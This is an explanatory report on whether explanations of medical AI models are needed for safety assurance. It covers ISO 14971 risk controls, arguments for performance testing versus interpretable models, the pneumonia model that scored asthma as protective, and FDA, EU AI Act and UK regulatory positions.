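Monitoring can reveal that a device has become less accurate without showing why, and explanations may help find the cause. A method such as SHAP could track how much each input contributes to a model's scores over time. Suppose a hospital's laboratory starts to report creatinine in micromoles per liter instead of milligrams per deciliter, so that a normal value of 1.0 becomes about 88. The average contribution of creatinine to a kidney-risk score would jump, and an engineer would know to check that input. Monitoring the inputs alone would also catch this fault. Contributions are more useful when many inputs have shifted slightly and the engineer needs to know which shifts affect the output.

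There is little public evidence that explanation features have helped people trace failures in marketed devices. The clearest success, the discovery of the COVID-19 shortcut, involved research models and required an experiment as well as saliency maps. In the sepsis case, the researchers compared when predictions were made with when clinicians placed orders, which required detailed hospital records but no explanation of any individual score.

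RSNA asks for records of this kind. It wants makers to publish a history of every version and change, and to keep old versions available so that radiologists can investigate discrepancies after an update. It also wants users as well as vendors to be able to report deviations in performance directly to the FDA. To reconstruct a single wrong output, an investigator would need:

- the input exactly as the device received it, after any resizing or unit conversion;
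- the version of the model and the settings in use, including the alert threshold;
- the output, and any explanation the clinician saw;
- the clinician's decision and the diagnosis that was eventually confirmed.

With the first two items, an engineer can rerun most current models, alter part of the input and see what changes the result. The engineer can also calculate a saliency map or Shapley values years later. A stored input is therefore more useful to an investigator than a stored heatmap, though the heatmap can show what might have misled the clinician. The audit by Salih and colleagues showed that few public summaries indicate whether a product keeps such records.

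Generative devices are harder to investigate because the same input can produce a different reply the next day. The maker has to save the whole conversation as it happens, along with any hidden instructions and documents the model received. The maker also still needs access to the version of the language model that produced the reply. If an outside developer has retired that version, nobody can repeat the conversation to find out what caused the error.

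## Does safety assurance need explanations? The arguments and how regulators weigh them

Explanations of opaque models are often inaccurate and have seldom helped clinicians catch wrong outputs. Performance tests also miss some problems, which monitoring can take years to find. Whether regulators should require explanations therefore depends on what explanations add to the other evidence. Manufacturers usually organize that evidence under ISO 14971, a risk management standard that the FDA recognizes.

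### Where explanations fit in a safety case

ISO 14971 treats harm from a device as the result of a chain of events. Harm is mainly injury or damage to health, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes someone to a hazard. The maker estimates the probability and severity of each harm, adds risk controls where needed, and evaluates the remaining, or residual, risk. The maker then weighs the overall residual risk against the device's benefits. The standard does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so the maker has to set its own criteria.

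Suppose a hospital uses software to score patients for sepsis, and 1,000 of the patients it scores each year have sepsis. The hazard is a wrongly low score, which the software gives to 100 of these patients. The hazardous situation arises when a clinician relies on that score and delays treatment. Clinicians recognize the sepsis anyway in 70 of the 100, so treatment is delayed for the other 30. If one delay in ten causes serious harm, three patients a year are seriously harmed.

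The standard's preferred risk control is safe design, followed by protective measures in the device or its manufacture, and then safety information and training for users. The table gives an invented effect for each.

| Risk control | Example | Effect | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 3 |
| Safer design | Retrain the model on better data | Wrongly low scores fall from 100 to 50 | 1.5 |
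| Protective measure | Withhold the score if a key laboratory result is missing | 40 of the 100 wrong scores never appear | 1.8 |
| Information | List the inputs that counted most toward each score | Clinicians recognize 75 of the 100 cases | 2.5 |
| The same information, if it makes clinicians more trusting | The same list | Clinicians recognize only 60 of the 100 cases | 4 |

The first two controls work before anyone reads a score, but the list works only if a busy clinician reads it and draws the right conclusion. The effect of an on-screen explanation would still depend on the reader, even though a maker could argue that the explanation is part of the design.

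ISO 14971 also requires makers to verify that each control is effective and to check whether it creates new risks. A maker that relies on a heatmap to control wrong outputs therefore needs evidence that clinicians catch more of them with the heatmap than without it. The same applies to a maker that relies on clinician review. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* from the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), describes a pilot in which clinicians at two hospital organizations read chest X-rays with AI. Their agreement with the AI rose over time in Glasgow but stayed fairly stable in Leeds. The Glasgow readers were all trainees and some worked at night, while three of the four Leeds readers had more than ten years' experience. These results are interim, and more agreement is not always a mistake, but they suggest that human review may be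 a weaker control in some hospitals than in others.

Explanations can also help identify hazards. A developer might use SHAP to find that a model relies on an irrelevant input, and then retrain it. The retrained model is the risk control, and the explanation only helped find the problem. The standard also requires makers to collect and review information about the device after release, and an explanation may suggest why an output was wrong. In both cases an engineer can test the suggestion before acting on it.

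A companion guide, BS/AAMI 34971, applies ISO 14971 to machine learning. According to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, the guide defines explainability as presenting the important factors behind a decision in a way people can understand, including the weight of each input where possible. If the system is too opaque for a full explanation, the maker should justify this and add suitable mitigations, so an opaque model can still have a sound safety case.

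### A proposal for England's safety standards

England's health service has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for makers and DCB0160 for the organizations that deploy it. Both require a hazard log, which records each hazard with its controls and evidence, and a clinical safety case, which gives the argument that the residual risks are acceptable. Neither specifies what an AI product should show about how its model works.

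Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes adding evidence from explanations to these documents at five checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Evidence to add | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Which inputs matter most across all patients, and signs of bias | Hazard log |
| Validation | Whether explanations of individual cases fit clinical expectations | Risk management file |
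| Clinical evaluation | Whether clinicians can understand and use the explanations | Clinical evaluation report |
| Risk control | A summary linking the model's behavior to each safety argument | Clinical safety case |
| Monitoring after release | Whether the explanations change over time | Surveillance plan and reports |

The proposal would not create new documents or change how organizations comply with the standards. It is the work of one independent researcher and is not health service policy.

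Gigiu gives the example of a simulated sepsis model. SHAP shows that the model gives too much weight to age and white blood cell count and too little to lactate and breathing rate, so it might miss patients with unusual symptoms. The safety team records this as a hazard, and the developers add data and retrain the model, after which SHAP shows a better balance. LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single prediction, suggests that individual scores follow the expected physiology.

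The first half of this example is convincing because SHAP gives the team a specific danger to investigate. The second half is weaker because a better balance of inputs does not show that the model now misses fewer patients, and the example reports no accuracy before or after retraining. Lago and colleagues use "plausibility" to mean agreement with expected physiology, and an explanation can be plausible without matching the model's calculation. To close the hazard, the team would need to test the new model on patients with unusual symptoms.

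Gigiu states that nobody has tested the framework in the health service and that it needs trials in working hospitals. He also says that explanations should support performance, bias and safety testing, not replace it. Elsewhere he describes explanations as core safety evidence instead of supplementary material, which is hard to reconcile with this supporting role and fits the evidence less well.

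### The case for performance first

Three publications make the best-known case against requiring explanations. They are London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), and *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* by Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021). Their arguments differ in emphasis but can be combined as follows:

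1. A device is acceptable if it does enough good to outweigh its harms, and well-designed studies can measure both.
2. Medicine already relies on treatments whose mechanism is unknown if studies show that they work.
3. Current explanations of opaque models are poor guides to individual outputs.
4. Requiring explanations would lead makers to choose less accurate models or to add displays that mislead users.
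5. Regulators should therefore require strong evidence of performance instead of explanations.

A thought experiment from Ramachandram and colleagues, who favor interpretable models, shows the appeal of the first premise. An unexplained diagnostic tool is wrong 2 percent of the time, while a physician who can explain every decision is wrong 15 percent of the time. Ramachandram and colleagues expect most people to hesitate to trust the tool. But among 1,000 patients, the physician would make 150 errors and the tool 20, and few patients would knowingly accept the extra 130 in exchange for explanations.

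Critics of the first premise question whether the 2 percent in the thought experiment is reliable. A study measures performance in particular patients, at particular hospitals, under current medical practice. If the model relies on something that changes, the error rate may rise without warning. Defenders reply that an explained model can fail in a new hospital too, and that the remedy is to test more widely and keep monitoring. That is true, but knowing what a model relies on can help a hospital decide which changes call for a new test.

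For the second premise, London points to drugs such as aspirin and lithium. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but researchers did not work out how it relieves pain until the 1970s. Lithium is still a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, although its mechanism is only partly understood. Conversely, a treatment with a convincing mechanism can turn out to be harmful. Doctors once gave certain drugs after a heart attack to suppress irregular heartbeats, which are linked to sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but a trial was needed to show that the treatment was unsafe. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, reported in 1991, 63 of 755 patients who took one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo.

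The comparison with drugs has two weaknesses. A pill is chemically the same in every hospital, whereas a model's inputs depend on local scanners, record systems and habits. New drugs also usually go through randomized trials, which few AI devices do. London's defenders can answer that both differences are reasons to test AI devices better, not to explain them. That answer is sound, but it means the comparison does not justify accepting opaque devices on the evidence many of them have now.

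The third premise has the most experimental support. Ghassemi and colleagues argue that explanation methods cannot reassure a clinician that an individual decision is correct, and Babic and colleagues warn that post hoc rationales give a false sense of understanding. Rudin objects that both criticisms concern post hoc explanations, whereas an interpretable model is its own explanation. The premise also has little bearing on developers' use of explanations. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help find faults and audit systems, so they mainly oppose relying on them at the bedside.

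The fourth premise is a prediction about how makers would respond to a rule requiring explanations. If any explanation were acceptable, they would probably add many untested heatmaps, since those are easy to produce. Requiring interpretable models would avoid this but might exclude the most accurate products. How much accuracy would be lost depends on the task, and this is also the main factual dispute about the opposing case.

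### The case for understanding

Rudin (2019) makes the leading case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Other writers add arguments about patients' rights and legal responsibility. Together they give the following case:

1. Test data often have the same flaws as training data, so a model can pass a test for the wrong reason.
2. People who can follow a model's calculation can find some of these faults before the model affects patients.
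3. An interpretable model is often as accurate as an opaque one.
4. Patients are entitled to reasons for decisions about them, and someone must be answerable for mistakes.
5. Makers should therefore use an interpretable model for high-stakes decisions when one performs as well.

Rudin's conclusion is more moderate than a ban on opaque models, and she also suggests a weaker rule that would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate an interpretable one was. A regulator could adopt this rule fairly easily, and it would show how much accuracy, if any, patients gain from the opaque model.

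Supporters of performance testing can answer the first premise by asking for independent data from other hospitals. Testing on such data catches many faults, but in the COVID-19 study some of the possible shortcuts worked in both sets of images. No practical number of test sites guarantees that a shortcut will fail at one of them.

The second premise depends on people recognizing a fault when they see it, but experts can be misled by what they already believe. Ramachandram and colleagues cite research in which experts trusted explanations that agreed with their prior knowledge, while laypeople gave more weight to whether the explanation matched the model. A physician might therefore approve a familiar but wrong rule and reject a correct one that is new. The best reply is that an inspection only has to identify possible faults, which the developers can then check with data.

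Rudin supports the third premise by arguing that many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. This is most plausible for data with named variables, such as age and blood pressure, and harder to apply to free text. In the UK pilot, the company OncoFlow compared ways of extracting facts from breast cancer reports. It expected simpler methods to be easier to explain and language models to perform better. According to MHRA, the rule-based system handled dates and numbers well but performed poorly overall, because it could not connect findings across reports written in different styles. The best language model extracted up to 90 percent of the relevant information accurately.

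That result is evidence against the third premise for this task, but it is not decisive. The rules searched for fixed patterns of characters, an old and limited technique, and the regulator's team did not have access to the test data. MHRA's report on its explainability workshop does not settle the question either. It lists as a finding from earlier work that the need to trade accuracy for interpretability is a myth, but its summary refers to an "ongoing tension between performance and explainability".

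The fourth premise combines two claims, one of which is partly about what patients want to know. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* reports that Henrietta Hughes, England's Patient Safety Commissioner, says patients want to know when AI is used, that it supports clinicians instead of replacing them, and that accountability is clear. A hospital could satisfy all three with an opaque model. A physician can also give a patient medical reasons for a biopsy, such as the size and shape of a lump, without knowing how the software scored the scan.

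Those reasons are not enough when the score itself determines what the patient gets. If a program puts someone low on a waiting list, that person can't point out an error without knowing which facts counted against them. Patients therefore have a stronger claim to reasons in rationing and triage than when software helps a radiologist read a scan.

Surveys can overstate the demand for explanations. Of 16 clinicians OncoFlow surveyed, 12 rated understanding the AI's reasoning as extremely important, and only one was comfortable accepting a recommendation without reasons. But people tend to say they want an explanation when asked because they don't think of the drawbacks, according to earlier research reviewed in *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026). It would be better to ask clinicians how much accuracy or time they would give up for an explanation.

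Some argue that explanations are needed to assign responsibility, because nobody can fairly assign blame for an error without knowing its cause. In England and Wales, a group of senior lawyers has confirmed that AI has no legal personality, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*, so legal responsibility has to fall on a person or an organization. An explanation might help a court decide whether a faulty model or a careless user caused an injury. Babic and colleagues doubt this, because a post hoc account may not give the real reason for the output. Stored inputs and the exact version of the model would usually be better evidence, since an expert could rerun the case. An explanation might also shift blame to the clinician who saw it, even if few clinicians would have noticed the error.

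### The pneumonia model that scored asthma as protective

Advocates of interpretable models often cite a 1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*). A neural network ranked patients' risks most accurately, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical model.

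The researchers also trained a system that wrote its predictions as readable rules. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have denied patients with asthma the care that had lowered their risk. The neural network had learned from the same data and might have had the same fault, or others that nobody knew about. The researchers decided that the network was too risky and chose logistic regression instead.

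An ordinary performance test on stored records would not have found the fault, because the prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care. Records from other hospitals would not have revealed it either if those hospitals also treated asthma patients intensively.

A randomized trial could have found it, but more patients would probably have died. Suppose that one pneumonia patient in ten has asthma, that 5 percent of these patients die under usual care, and that 15 percent would die if the model sent them all home. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 140 asthma patients in each group, or about 2,800 pneumonia patients in total. Seven asthma patients would die under usual care and 21 under the model. A safety committee might stop the trial early, but some of the 14 extra deaths would already have happened.

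Even then, the researchers might miss the fault. If 11 percent of all patients die under usual care and the model does not affect deaths among those without asthma, the overall death rate in the model's group would rise only to 12 percent. A trial of that size could easily produce such a difference by chance. The researchers would find the fault only if they analyzed asthma patients separately.

Inspection exposed no patients to danger and required only someone with medical knowledge to read the rules. But rejecting the neural network meant using a model that ranked patients less accurately. Newer methods have reduced this loss of accuracy. Caruana and colleagues later trained an interpretable model on data from about 14,000 pneumonia patients. In this model, each input has its own curve showing how it changes the risk, and certain pairs of inputs have extra terms. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly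 better than the 0.846 of a random forest, an opaque method that combines many decision trees.

The new model also learned that asthma lowers the risk, so interpretability alone did not make it safe. A person still had to notice the asthma term and correct it. This is easier in an interpretable model, where a person can change one term and see the effect. Deleting asthma from a neural network's inputs might not work, because the network could infer it from other information in the record.

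The example gives less support for showing explanations at the bedside. A physician who saw "asthma: lowers risk" beside a patient's score might object, but a tired physician might not. Either way, the model would still give wrong advice about every other asthma patient.

Testers could also have found the fault without understanding the neural network. They could have changed the asthma entry in several hundred records from "no" to "yes" and checked whether the predicted risk fell. They could have run the same test on every input in an afternoon. Even more simply, a team doing a hazard analysis under ISO 14971 could have asked whether past treatment had affected the outcomes the model was learning to predict. The pneumonia case is therefore a strong argument for examining what a model has learned before anyone uses it, but it does not show that the final product must be interpretable.

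### How the FDA's documents weigh the two

The FDA's rules and guidance suggest an order of priority between explanations and performance, although the agency has never published a formula for weighing them. A maker can meet the legal standards for authorization without explaining individual outputs, as the maker of IDx-DR did.

Explanation has its greatest legal effect on decision support software that the FDA never reviews. The review criterion in effect lets a professional's understanding replace the agency's review, but the law does not let an explanation make up for a device's poor performance.

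The FDA's 2025 draft follows much the same order of preference as ISO 14971, because it advises makers to test warnings and explanation displays rather than assume they work. Its request for a detailed model description suggests that the agency wants some understanding of how a device works, mostly for its own use and mostly of the overall design.

This is closer to the performance-first position, but both London and Babic et al. assume that strong clinical evidence will take the place of explanations. The FDA has cleared many devices without a prospective trial, so a device can reach the market with neither strong clinical evidence nor explanations.

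### What European law requires

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which already applies, requires a device's benefits to outweigh its risks and uses the same order of preference for risk controls as ISO 14971. It contains no general duty to explain an individual output.

The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk AI systems. These include AI medical devices that need assessment by an outside body, as most diagnostic software does. Three of its articles are relevant:

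- **Article 13, transparency.** A system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. A deployer is an organization or person using the system professionally, such as a hospital. The instructions must cover accuracy, limitations and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.
- **Article 14, human oversight.** The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it.
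- **Article 86, the right to an explanation.** A person significantly affected by certain decisions can ask the deployer for a clear account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

Articles 13 and 14 do not require an interpretable model. The words "where applicable" suggest that a system may have no explanation feature, and a clinician can interpret an output in the ordinary sense by knowing what a score means and how often it is wrong. A court or regulator could read the articles more strictly, since the Act does not define how much explanation is enough. Ramachandram and colleagues see this as a common problem, since few rules define a sufficient explanation or specify how to measure one.

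Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, whereas medical devices are classed as high-risk through Annex I. A patient therefore has no right under Article 86 to an explanation merely because a hospital used an AI device to read a scan. However, Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients and for deciding who is eligible for public health services, where patients have the strongest claim to an explanation.

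Commentary on the Act often misses such details. Ramachandram and colleagues write that the Act gives individuals a right to explanations of algorithmic decisions, but they don't mention the limit. Gigiu cites Articles 61 and 62 for monitoring after sale, but those numbers come from an earlier draft. In the final Act, the duties are in Articles 72 and 73.

As enacted in 2024, the Act applied the high-risk duties to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from August 2, 2027. In its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2, 2028, at the latest. The next month it proposed moving medical devices to a part of Annex I to which most of the high-risk duties do not directly apply. These amendments affect both the date and whether Articles 13 and 14 apply to a device, so its maker should check the current consolidated text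 of the Act.

### What the UK regulator asks

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 require a product's benefits to outweigh its known and reasonably foreseeable risks, which makers should reduce mainly through safe design. The regulator, MHRA, found that the relevant standards do not define explainability requirements for AI devices. It also noted that many devices in use, some in high-risk settings, are not fully explainable but are acceptable under existing rules. It concluded that the need for explanation depends on the device's type, risk and intended use.

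The pilot's recommendations are advice for future guidance and do not bind manufacturers. Under these recommendations, developers should fit explanations to the clinical question, the risk and the time available. Regulators may need an explanation of how the whole model behaves, while clinicians and patients may need one for a single case. Where appropriate, a model should also show what it left out, which could help users notice omissions. If a cancer tool lists the reports it used, a physician can notice that the latest scan is missing without understanding the model's calculation.

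Participants in the explainability workshop also raised doubts about the methods. MHRA said its earlier work had found that explanation methods often add another layer of interpretation without revealing how the model works, which can increase the risk of human error. Participants still thought that poor explanations could lead to blind trust. Both dangers are real, and the workshop did not measure which is greater. The workshop report states that it is not formal policy.

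The UK has since held a wider review through the independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which published its recommendations on September 10, 2026. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability post market surveillance* (2026) reports that some respondents to the commission's consultation asked for transparency, explainability and human oversight. The final report recommends continuous monitoring in real use and found that public support depends on strong safety standards, human oversight and openness about when AI is used, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026). The commission also recommends authorizing new AI products in stages, which Healthcare Management compares to the "L-plates" on British learner drivers' cars.

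The government accepted all 44 recommendations on October 6, 2026, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). On the same day, the device regulator opened applications for the next phase of its pilot program, which will focus on monitoring devices after sale. Accepting the recommendations does not change the 2002 regulations, so manufacturers will have no new legal duties until the government turns the recommendations into law.
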